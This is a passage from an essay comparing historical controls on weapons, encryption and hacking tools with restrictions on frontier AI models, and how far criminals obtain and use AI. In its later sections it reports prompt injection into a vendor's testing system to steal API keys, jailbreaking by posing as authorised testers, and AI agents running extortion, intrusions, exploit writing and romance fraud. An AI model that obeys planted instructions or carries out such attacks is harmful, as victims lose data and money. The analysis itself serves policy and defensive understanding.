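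The case gives mixed support to the claim about states and criminals. A group outside the state obtained a chemical weapon, which ordinary people lacked, but money and contempt for the law were not enough to get it a biological one, because its members were not skilled enough at biology. Legal controls deserve little credit for that failure, since the treaty banning possession of chemical weapons came into force only in 1997 and the older treaty on biological weapons did not stop the sect from trying.

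This is a single case, and the only other known attempt to make and spread anthrax as a weapon outside a state programme succeeded. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them, although a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the years of practice and the official laboratory that Aum lacked.

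### Satellite positioning and drones

The United States once limited the accuracy of the Global Positioning System (GPS) for civilians, but later gave up this control. GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for the US military and an open one for everybody else. From 1990 the military added deliberate errors to the open signal, which made civilian receivers inaccurate by up to about 100 metres. Civilians could lawfully get around this by using ground stations at known positions, which measured the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran some of these stations. During the Gulf War the military turned the errors off because it had too few military receivers and many soldiers were carrying civilian ones.

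President Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000, and civilian positions became roughly ten times as accurate overnight. Criminals benefited too. The gunmen who attacked Mumbai in 2008, for example, navigated there by sea with handheld GPS receivers. The US military kept its encrypted signal, the ability to jam the open one in a war zone, and export controls on receivers built for the speeds and altitudes of missiles. More accurate positions did not give civilians the power of an army, because the army's main advantage was in the weapons that GPS guides.

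Large armed drones need runways, satellite links and maintenance crews, and they have mostly spread from state to state. Small drones became cheap because the phone industry had driven down the price of cameras, sensors and batteries, and from about 2013 anyone could buy a ready-to-fly camera drone. By late 2016 the Islamic State was using such drones around Mosul to watch enemy troops, and it was soon dropping grenades from them. Mexican police found a drone carrying a bomb in 2017, and cartels have since attacked police and rivals from the air.

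Nobody had seriously tried to keep small drones from the public before cartels and insurgents began using them, so they are not an example of a control that restricted only law-abiding people. The cartels bought their drones on the ordinary consumer market. Insurgents soon lost their lead over states. By 2024 Ukraine was making more than a million small drones a year, far more than any insurgent group has ever fielded.

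### Three theories of who can adopt a technology

Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains such differences by how much money each adopter has to spend and how far it must reorganise itself to use the innovation. Expensive innovations stay with rich states. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation favour young organisations, which have fewer habits to break. His evidence is four case studies: battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. Suicide bombing is the most striking case because it costs very little, yet old groups such as the IRA and the Basque group ETA never took it up, while many newer ones did.

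The theory fits small drones well, since they are cheap and a young insurgent army adopted them early. Its weakness is that an organisation's willingness to reorganise is hard to measure in advance, so Horowitz relies on substitutes such as the organisation's age. He also treats money as the main barrier to nuclear weapons, but the history Hymans records suggests that a state can pay for a bomb project and still ruin it through bad management.

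Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy because they now have so many interacting parts that a thief with the plans still lacks most of what the builder knows. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to match HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that had made all others obsolete. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior despite extensive Chinese espionage. The comparison rests mainly on these two cases, and the J-20's actual performance is secret.

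*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), by the same two authors, argued that drones would spread more slowly than people feared because advanced ones need so much support. This was largely right about large drones. But that same year, the Islamic State was flying shop-bought drones that were good enough for its purposes. A theory based on the best version of a technology can fail to predict what people do with a cheap substitute.

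Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a technology with very many uses makes a country powerful when it spreads through the whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools across many industries, helped by its large number of ordinary mechanical engineers. Ding is explaining economic growth, and he draws on three industrial revolutions that each took decades. His theory therefore has little bearing on an attack, for which a single capable group may be enough.

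### What carries over to AI

Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, takes a lot of scarce equipment, a lot of electricity and people who have done it before. Stealing a laboratory's training methods would be much like Khan's theft of enrichment blueprints, because the thief would still have to build the plant. Pakistan needed more than two years to get from those blueprints to its first enriched uranium.

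Chips are a weaker bottleneck than enriched uranium, though. Manufacturers sell them by the million for ordinary business, buyers smuggle some, and no agency inspects the world's data centres as the IAEA inspected Iran. Copying is also quicker than Gilli and Gilli's argument would suggest. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to eight months, compared with twelve years for the stealth fighter. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is probably part of the reason. It has no equivalent for fighters, because rivals could not pay to use an F-22.

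Running a copied model does not require the training staff's skill, because the weights already contain the results of that skill, and the copy works as well as the original. None of the controlled hardware can be copied this way. Someone who steals a bomb, for example, cannot duplicate it. Dennis gives a closer parallel from biology, where a method for copying DNA at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that laboratories can now buy. A group with the weights and enough rented hardware is like a laboratory with that machine, so the nuclear record gives little reason to expect it to fail.

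The group still needs skill to use the model. Aum's biologists failed in the laboratory, and a model would help such a group only as far as it could supply what they lacked. Horowitz's second cost also helps to explain why a small gang may start using a newly released model months before a hospital does.

On the fourth step, the history of controlled hardware gives some support to the part of the claim about states and very little to the part about criminals. Nuclear controls limited nuclear weapons to a few governments and kept organised crime from getting any. Criminals easily got satellite positioning and small drones, but so did everyone else. Groups such as Hezbollah have large armed drones only because a state supplied them. Sarin is the only one of these technologies that a criminal group made for itself and the public did not have.

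But the public had no use for sarin, and strict controls on nerve agents and plutonium deprive law-abiding people of almost nothing, whereas a hospital that cannot use a good AI model goes without its help every day. GPS is a better precedent because the public has a use for it. The US government opened GPS to everyone but kept restricting the receivers that a missile would need, much as Anthropic sells Fable 5 to everyone but blocks certain requests. The line was easy to draw for GPS because missiles travel much faster and higher than most civilian vehicles. It is harder to draw in computer security, where a defender's request can look just like an attacker's, as Hugging Face's staff found when commercial models refused to help them.

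## Comparing with history: encryption, hacking tools and spyware

Anyone can copy an encryption program or a hacking tool as easily as model weights, so if any earlier controls restricted only people who obey the law, the controls on these tools are the most likely to have done so.

### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996 the US government kept commercial encryption software on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA, but Americans could use any encryption software within the country. In 1994 the State Department ruled that the textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported freely, but it refused a licence for a disk containing the book's printed code.

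Zimmermann released PGP in June 1991, and copies were abroad within days, so anyone there who wanted strong encryption, including criminals, hardly had to wait for it. US Customs investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program from it, which broke no law.

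Ordinary people abroad waited years for strong encryption, because they used whatever came with their software. A key is a number that an eavesdropper has to guess, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992 the US government gave quick export approval to products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape sold its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Many Americans also ended up with the weak version, because they had to prove where they lived to download the strong one.

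Some foreign institutions got an exemption. From 1997, exported browsers could switch to 128-bit keys when they connected to an approved bank. Every copy already contained the strong encryption code, and a special certificate on the bank's server unlocked it. This early trusted-access programme worked much like Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The United States relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. At the end of 1996, the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A year later, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than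 the United States. New rules in January 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

The controls delayed law-abiding foreigners for roughly five years, counting from the first secure browsers, and barely delayed anyone with a motive. That fits the old slogan, but most criminals evidently didn't bother to use their advantage. Dorothy Denning and William Baugh estimated in *Encryption and Evolving Technologies as Tools of Organized Crime and Terrorism* (1997) that at least 500 criminal cases worldwide had involved encryption. One was the case of Aum Shinrikyo, whose files the Japanese police could read because they found the key on a floppy disk.

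Offenders' laziness is also the best argument for controls on encryption. As long as people had to seek out strong encryption, the police could still read what careless offenders wrote. In 1996 a National Research Council committee considered this argument and concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

### What the weakened versions cost later

Software continued to support the weak encryption after the rules that had required it ended. Servers and browsers kept the code to remain compatible with old software, and many operators never removed it after 2000.

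In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. The attacker sits between a user and a website and alters their opening messages, so that the server offers an export-grade key and a faulty browser accepts it. These keys were of a different type from Netscape's 40-bit ones, and breaking one took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Scans by the University of Michigan found that more than a third of secure websites with certificates that browsers trust still offered export-grade keys, including the NSA's own site. Logjam, another attack on leftover export code, followed in May and affected about 8% of the million most popular sites.

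There seem to be no public reports of a large criminal campaign using either attack, so the known harm is mostly the work of finding and removing the old code. But the people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to expose.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It lets an attacker take over a machine without the user doing anything, and each captured machine can then attack others. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. The agency has never officially confirmed that it lost the tool.

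An FBI affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice gives most of the dates. Microsoft released a software update (a patch) that fixed the flaw on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 15 April, or on 14 April according to CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' computer security team. On 9 May a security company, RiskSense, posted its own reconstruction so that professionals could test their clients' systems. Three days later the WannaCry ransomware, which probably contained some of RiskSense's code, began to spread around the world.

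WannaCry provides an unusually good comparison because its makers had already used it without EternalBlue. Earlier versions, from February to April 2017, encrypted files in nearly the same way but relied on stolen passwords to spread, and only within networks the attackers had already entered. They hit few victims. The May version reached hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. In England it affected at least 80 of the National Health Service's 236 trusts, including 37 that were infected, and hospitals cancelled 6,912 appointments in a week. Nearly all of that difference came from EternalBlue, which the attackers had not built themselves. Every victim was running unpatched Windows, and Microsoft had at first issued no patch for old versions such as Windows XP.

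According to the affidavit, the hackers who used the stolen state weapon were working for North Korea, so the attack was not simply organised crime. NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, followed on 27 June and also used the leaked tools, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). In October 2020 a grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* puts the losses from NotPetya at nearly $1 billion for three victims alone, while CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide.

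Ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue, but more quietly. The security firm Proofpoint found that someone was using it to install Adylkuzz, a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The campaign had begun by 2 May, and perhaps as early as 24 April. That was before WannaCry and less than three weeks after the leak.

Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that another espionage group used a variant of a related NSA tool, DoublePulsar, in an attack in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published their version. The group, which Axios links to China, may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, a state can let others copy an exploit just by using it. Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* reports strong evidence that a second Chinese group had the actual files of another exploit from the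 same collection.

### The manager at Trenchant

Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the US government and selected allies. Peter Williams, formerly of Australia's signals intelligence agency, had been selling Trenchant's products to Russia for two and a half years when the company promoted him to general manager in October 2024.

Court records summarised in Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* show how Williams took and sold the code. He copied it from a Trenchant network that had no connection to the internet onto a portable drive, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent it to a Russian broker under the name John Taylor. His first contract, in April 2022, was for about $240,000. When Trenchant learnt that a foreign broker had one of its components, it put Williams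 in charge of the employee running the investigation. He signed his last sale in June 2025, for $500,000, and met the FBI a few days later.

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets and admitted taking eight exploit components. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, the same day. The Treasury's statement, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, says the firm resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user" but does not name the buyer. Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold.

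The public evidence traces the tools only as far as the broker, Operation Zero. One of the people under sanctions is a suspected member of Trickbot, a ransomware gang that has attacked American hospitals, but the government accuses him of helping the broker's owner and does not say that the gang received the tools. Operation Zero openly advertises the Russian government as a customer, so the evidence points to one state's tools reaching a dealer who supplies a rival state.

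### Coruna

Criminals obtained an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna. It contains 23 exploits, which combine into five complete ways of taking over a phone when its owner visits a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three users of the kit in 2025. In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used parts of it. During the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, a financially motivated group in China had put it on many fake finance and gambling sites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone, regardless of location.

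This last group had added its own software to search phones for bank details and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. A language model appears to have written parts of that code. The exploits were more professional, with detailed documentation in native English.

Google says it is unclear how the kit passed between the three groups, but infers an active market in second-hand exploits. The kit's origin is also disputed. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) shows that one of the kit's exploits is an updated version of one used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security firm found on its own staff's phones and exposed in 2023. Kaspersky is confident that one author wrote the most deeply embedded exploits in both. *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), from the phone-security company iVerify, says that the United States built the kit and later lost it to a leak or theft.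 Neither Google nor Kaspersky makes that judgement in its report.

The Justice Department's announcement of Williams's sentence in the Trenchant case doesn't mention Coruna. The case could fill the gap, since Williams was selling exploits during the right years, but similar timing is weak evidence when several firms and agencies do this kind of work.

Coruna was old by the time criminals had it. It worked on iPhone software up to version 17.2.1, from December 2023, and Apple had fixed one of the main flaws it exploited in January 2024. Anybody who had installed updates in the previous year and a half was safe.

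### Commercial spyware

Coruna's first known user was a customer of the spyware industry, which sells hacking to governments that cannot do it themselves. The industry's best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus can infect a phone without its owner tapping a link, then read messages and turn on the microphone.

The industry has spread this ability to many more states than could have built it. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies, that bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar figure in 2023, at least 80 countries in ten years. NSO alone said in 2021 that it had 60 customers in 40 countries. Some buyers were already skilled, including the FBI, which bought a Pegasus licence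 and says it only tested the product.

The abuses are well documented, often by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. In 2016 it found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates who is now in prison. Poland's justice minister reported in 2024 that the previous government's agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people over six years, some of them opposition politicians. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. A jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages in 2025, which the judge later cut to $4 million.

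The evidence that spyware reaches criminals is thinner. In 2020 the journalists' network Forbidden Stories quoted a US drug-enforcement official who said that Mexican police with access to spyware sold it to the cartels. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged an NSO programmer with stealing the company's code and offering it online for $50 million. The clearest case before Coruna came from NSO's Italian competitor Hacking Team. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including an exploit for an unpatched flaw in Adobe's Flash Player. Criminals were using the exploit within about two days, and Adobe released a fix a day later.

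However, the Mexican allegation rests on an unnamed official, and the NSO thief was caught because his prospective buyer told the company. Hardly any confirmed Pegasus targets suggest that a gang was the operator. How NSO sells Pegasus helps explain this. According to filings in the WhatsApp case, a customer enters a phone number and NSO's own system does the rest, so a corrupt police officer can misuse the service or lend out a login but has no exploit to copy. NSO has also cut off customers. In terms of access tiers, NSO sells use of Pegasus but keeps possession of it, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

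That arrangement has done little to protect the activists, because their attackers were the paying customers. It also fails when the vendor has a leak or when several vendors buy from the same source. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes another iPhone exploit chain that multiple spyware companies and suspected state groups have used since at least November 2025.

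### From first holder to criminals

| Tool | First known holder | First known criminal use | Time from first holder | Time from escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | NSA, by about early 2012 | By 2 May 2017 (Adylkuzz) | At least five years | Under three weeks from publication |
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | Hacking Team, date unknown | About 7 July 2015 | Unknown | About two days from publication |
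| Trenchant's components | Trenchant, sold on from April 2022 | None confirmed | – | – |
| Coruna | Unknown developer, about December 2023 for the latest version | Late 2025 | About two years | Unknown; ten months from the first sighting |

The December 2023 date is an inference from Kaspersky's finding that the code checks for iPhone software released that month. Parts of the kit are older.

Publishing a hacking tool did far more to spread it to criminals than stealing it did. Once a tool was on the open internet, criminals and everyone else had it within days. When a tool was passed on privately, other spies got it first, and criminals got it later or, as far as anyone knows, not at all. Spies pay more, and a tool is worth most to them while few people know about it. Williams signed one contract for $2 million. A gang that wants money from careless phone owners can wait for the price to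 fall.

### The tools that stayed secret

A table of escaped tools can show how fast a tool spreads once it escapes, but not how likely it is to escape, because the table leaves out every tool that never did. It would look the same whether American agencies had lost thirty exploits out of forty or thirty out of a thousand.

Two things suggest that escape isn't rare. First, the NSA and the CIA, the main US hacking agencies, had both lost large collections of tools by the spring of 2017. The Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools came within months of a leak from the CIA, whose programmer Joshua Schulte gave its tools to WikiLeaks. Second, an internal CIA review admitted that the agency might never have noticed the theft if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet. Some escapes are also missing from the sample, and these are more likely to involve spies than criminals, because victims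 of ransomware know they've been attacked. Symantec, for example, didn't publish its findings about the spying group Buckeye until three years after the Hong Kong attack.

A holder can also lose its advantage without losing the tool, if somebody else finds the same flaw. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied 207 exploits that an unnamed private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits used zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. On average, a flaw remained publicly unknown for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. For a typical stockpile, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year.

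Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher rate in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 4,300 flaws reported in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. An older study by Andy Ozment, based on credits in Microsoft's security bulletins, put the rate at about 8%.

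An agency with 50 secret flaws would lose about three a year to outside discovery at RAND's rate, and eight to ten at the higher rate. The two studies used different samples. Herr and his colleagues used flaws that people had reported, in products that thousands of researchers search because they can earn rewards for finding flaws, so their sample leans towards flaws that are easy to find. RAND's sample came from a single skilled group that kept the flaws it found, which makes it closer to a government stockpile but limits it to one group's experience. RAND's figure is probably the better guide for a state's best tools, at least for the years it covers.

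Those years ended before AI models such as Mythos Preview could find flaws on their own. If several developers' models search the same software, they will presumably find many of the same flaws, and a flaw that used to stay secret for seven years may become known much sooner. This helps defenders only where someone installs the patches.

### What carries over to AI

Insider theft applies most directly to AI. Williams, a trusted manager, used a portable drive to take exploit components from a network with no internet connection. The weights of a frontier model are much larger than the eight components he took, but they would probably fit on a few drives. The comparison also holds for the market. A broker that pays millions for an exploit would easily see the value of a model that writes them, and its best customers would again be governments.

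Stolen exploits and stolen AI models differ most in how they lose their value. An exploit depends on one flaw, and once the software's maker patches that flaw, the exploit stops working on every updated machine. That is why the Russian broker paid Williams extra to keep what he sold working, in one case $10,000 a month. No patch disables a stolen model, which can keep looking for new flaws after defenders fix the ones it has found. Its user also doesn't need a support contract with the thief.

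But a stolen copy of a model also stops improving. If the length of tasks that frontier models can manage keeps doubling every four months, a copy that reached criminals two years late, as Coruna did, would manage tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as the frontier's. It would be obsolete well before then, because open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months, whereas there was no similar prospect of a free equivalent to EternalBlue. A stolen model gives a gang an advantage over its victims only during those months. A transfer as slow and private as Coruna's would take too long. A quick sale or a leak would deliver the model in time, but a leak would also make it available to a hospital's IT department on the same day.

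The hospital might still lose, because an old AI model would be enough to attack systems with known, unpatched flaws. WannaCry's worm hit only people who had not applied, or could not get, a fix for a known flaw, and Coruna was still being used to make money from unpatched iPhones nearly two years after Apple's update.

Export-grade encryption shows the risk of weakening what the public gets, though it is less similar to AI safeguards than it looks. The weak keys made users easier to attack, and they survived for fifteen years because they were built into millions of separate servers and browsers. Fable 5's classifiers run on Anthropic's machines, where Anthropic can change them for everyone at once. However, they can leave a defender without help during an attack.

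## Judging what organised crime holds and gains

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a criminal group using a restricted frontier model. Criminals use AI to extort money, defraud people and break into networks, but anyone can subscribe to or download the models they are known to use. Criminals often get access to these models through accounts stolen from paying customers.

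Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Russian-speaking criminals who tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. In one of those thefts, it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It then turned to the AI industry. It slipped malicious instructions into one AI vendor's automated testing system and so obtained the vendor's API keys, which let a program send requests to a model at the owner's expense. Within four days, the group attacked about thirty AI companies in a similar way. It tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, all of which failed.

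The claim about states and criminals is therefore right about what some criminals want. There is decent but incomplete evidence that they have not obtained it. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But Fable was on public sale for only about two of those months, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. A gang running stolen weights on its own hardware would also not appear in any developer's logs.

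### The models criminals use

Many criminals open an ordinary account and lie to the model, for example by claiming to be authorised security testers. Others steal API keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing company data and demanding payment, searched the networks they broke into for API keys and used those keys to run their own attacks. One key worked for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the traffic looked like the victim's own.

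Criminals also resell stolen AI access through underground services, according to Google findings reported in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Buyers can't be sure what they are getting. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly sent the requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic logins.

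Most stolen keys, like resold accounts, give access only to models with full safeguards. A key belonging to a member of a trusted-access programme would be worth much more, and some members will have poor security.

Open-weight models with their safeguards removed are harder to count. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026) describes a dark-web trade in language models that criminals have built themselves or adapted from legitimate products. Sellers can use malware samples or fraud guides to improve these models for a particular crime. When a gang runs such a model on its own machines, nobody else sees the requests, so the published cases probably overstate the share of criminals who use commercial models.

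### What Europol's assessments rest on

Europol, the EU's law-enforcement agency, bases its yearly cybercrime assessment mainly on intelligence from investigations it has supported, along with its specialists' judgement, outside reports and public information. Its evidence about criminal infrastructure is strong. In October 2025, for example, police arrested seven Latvians who ran about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards. Their customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts, many of them for fraud. Nothing in Europol's account of the case suggests that the network needed AI.

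In the clearest AI case in the 2026 assessment, a 28-year-old ran a subscription site for AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people in 2025. Europol notes that offenders often make such images on offline models to avoid content moderation, so withholding a frontier model would do little to stop them.

Europol gives less evidence for its broader statements about AI. It says fraudsters frequently rely on public models that have been jailbroken (tricked into ignoring their safeguards), and attributes this to "industry intelligence", meaning private companies. Its chapter on fraud treats AI that can plan and carry out crimes by itself as a developing threat, but its closing forecast says criminals have already begun to use such systems for entire operations. Europol cites no case in either passage.

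Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) draws on thousands of investigations and covers all organised crime. It describes AI as a catalyst for crime, making criminals faster and extending their reach. Its claim that autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI is conjecture.

### Extortion, fraud and software flaws

Case reports by developers and security firms show more precisely what AI does for a criminal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one extortionist who used the programming tool Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The tool scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped to collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft software. It then sorted the stolen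 files, used victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. As in most of these cases, it is not public how much anyone paid.

The ShinyHunters affiliates worked on a larger scale. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The criminals also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. Starting with a single stolen login token, they gained full control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

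Ransomware groups also divide work between people and models. In September 2026 an affiliate of the ransomware service 3AM attacked a group of British schools and encrypted 37 machines. Baciu writes in *3AM Hits European Schools* that this was the first such hybrid operation his firm, Bitdefender, had investigated. The investigators inferred the division of work from the timing of the commands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether it changed one detail or rewrote everything, while moving to a new task took minutes. This pattern suggests that a model handled the retries while a person chose the goals, but the evidence is indirect and cannot show which model was used.

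Fraud needs less technical skill but much more conversation. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were fake people played by Claude. Over two weeks, some 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep talking. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 for each known target. The studio paid real people to make the video calls that Claude couldn't.

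The reports on software flaws come closest to the abilities that developers restrict. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from simple prompting to systems of several AI agents that work on their own. One of these, exploit_agent, compares a program's code before and after a security update to find the flaw the update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google had not previously found attackers automating the whole process. Geekweek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi* reports that the suspected operator spoke Russian and mainly targeted French media, entertainment and education sites. The server already held stolen data, along with scripts for removing tools left by rival hackers.

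Exploit_agent attacks flaws that the software's maker has already found and fixed, so an organisation that updates quickly enough is safe from it. But ordinary models can also help to find unknown flaws. Anthropic caught a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose AI agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic classes the group as spies, but a gang could use the same method with an ordinary account until the developer noticed.

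These cases show that criminals can gain a lot without access to the best models. They don't show how common such crimes are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. A headline figure such as the one in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* is also unclear, because "linked" could mean a translated email or an agent running the whole break-in.

### Fraud operations, ransomware groups and cartels

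How much a criminal organisation gains from AI depends on which kind of worker it is short of. Large scam operations need people to talk to victims. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia were being forced to run online scams. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime put that year's losses from scams in East and South-East Asia at $18 billion to $37 billion. A cheap conversational model can replace many of these workers. Europol reports that voice bots already screen potential victims before a person takes over.

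Ransomware groups are much smaller and depend on technical skill. Many work as franchises, in which a core group maintains the software and affiliates carry out the attacks. Qilin, a leading group in 2025, lets affiliates keep 80% to 85% of each ransom, and newcomers can buy access to the latest LockBit ransomware for about $500. A coding agent can supply some of the skill a new affiliate lacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to make ransomware and sold it.

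Closed groups that develop their own tools probably have the most to gain from a restricted model. Cl0p, for example, is known for exploiting flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered. With a model like Mythos, it could find many more.

Drug cartels have the money to buy AI and could use violence to extort it, but they have less use for it because a model cannot carry cocaine across a border. A study published in *Science* in 2023 estimated that Mexican cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members.

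| | Scam operations | Ransomware groups | Drug cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Tens of billions of dollars a year in Asia | About $814 million in known payments worldwide in 2024 | Billions a year, but estimates vary widely |
| Staff | Hundreds of thousands, many of them captives | Small core teams, plus affiliates | Well over 100,000 in Mexico |
| Work that AI can take over | Conversations with victims | Breaking in, writing code, sorting stolen data | Some surveillance, planning and money laundering |
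| Model needed | A cheap conversational model | An ordinary coding agent, or a frontier model to find new flaws | Mostly ordinary models |

The figure of $814 million for ransom payments comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Dividing it among the groups helps to explain why none is known to have trained a frontier model. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. If they shared the money equally, each would get just under $7 million, and a core group that kept 15% to 20% would have little more than $1 million. Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. The biggest groups earn far more than the average, but ransomware brands tend to be short-lived, which makes a long research project a poor investment.

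Cartels and scam bosses could probably afford a data centre, but they could not move it if the police found out about it. Above all, they have little reason to build one when they can download a model that is only months behind the frontier.

### What a state can add

According to Europol, some states shelter criminals in return for services such as cyberattacks and money laundering, and can then deny any involvement. Others hire criminals, coerce them or use them without their knowledge. Qilin's core group appears to be based in Russia. LockBit's ransomware checks a computer's location to avoid infecting Russian-language systems, perhaps because its developers want to stay on good terms with the Russian authorities.

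A state that shelters a gang gives it time for slow work, such as cultivating an insider at an AI company. The state could also share a model that it had stolen or that its companies had built. Europol first suggests that working with states "might" give criminals access to cutting-edge tools, then lists advanced tools among the benefits they receive. Its discussion of these alliances gives no example of a state providing such a tool.

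A state has good reasons not to hand a gang the stolen weights of a frontier model. The gang could sell them, and the sale could expose the theft. It would be safer for the state to keep the weights and let the gang send requests to the model, or to break into a network itself and give the gang the login. Either way, the state could cut off the gang's access at any time, so it would keep most of the extra power.

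In 2026 some of these states may not have had much to share. Anthropic caught Russian spies, whose activity matched Midnight Blizzard, a known state-linked group, using ordinary Claude models against Ukrainian and other European targets. But China's own companies build models close to the frontier, so it could give a favoured group an unreleased one without stealing anything.

It can also be hard to tell whom an attacker works for. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an operator who directed more than ten AI models through chat apps. The activity involved emergency services and government systems in Taiwan, universities in Thailand and telephone data in Mexico, which could interest either a spy or someone who sells data.

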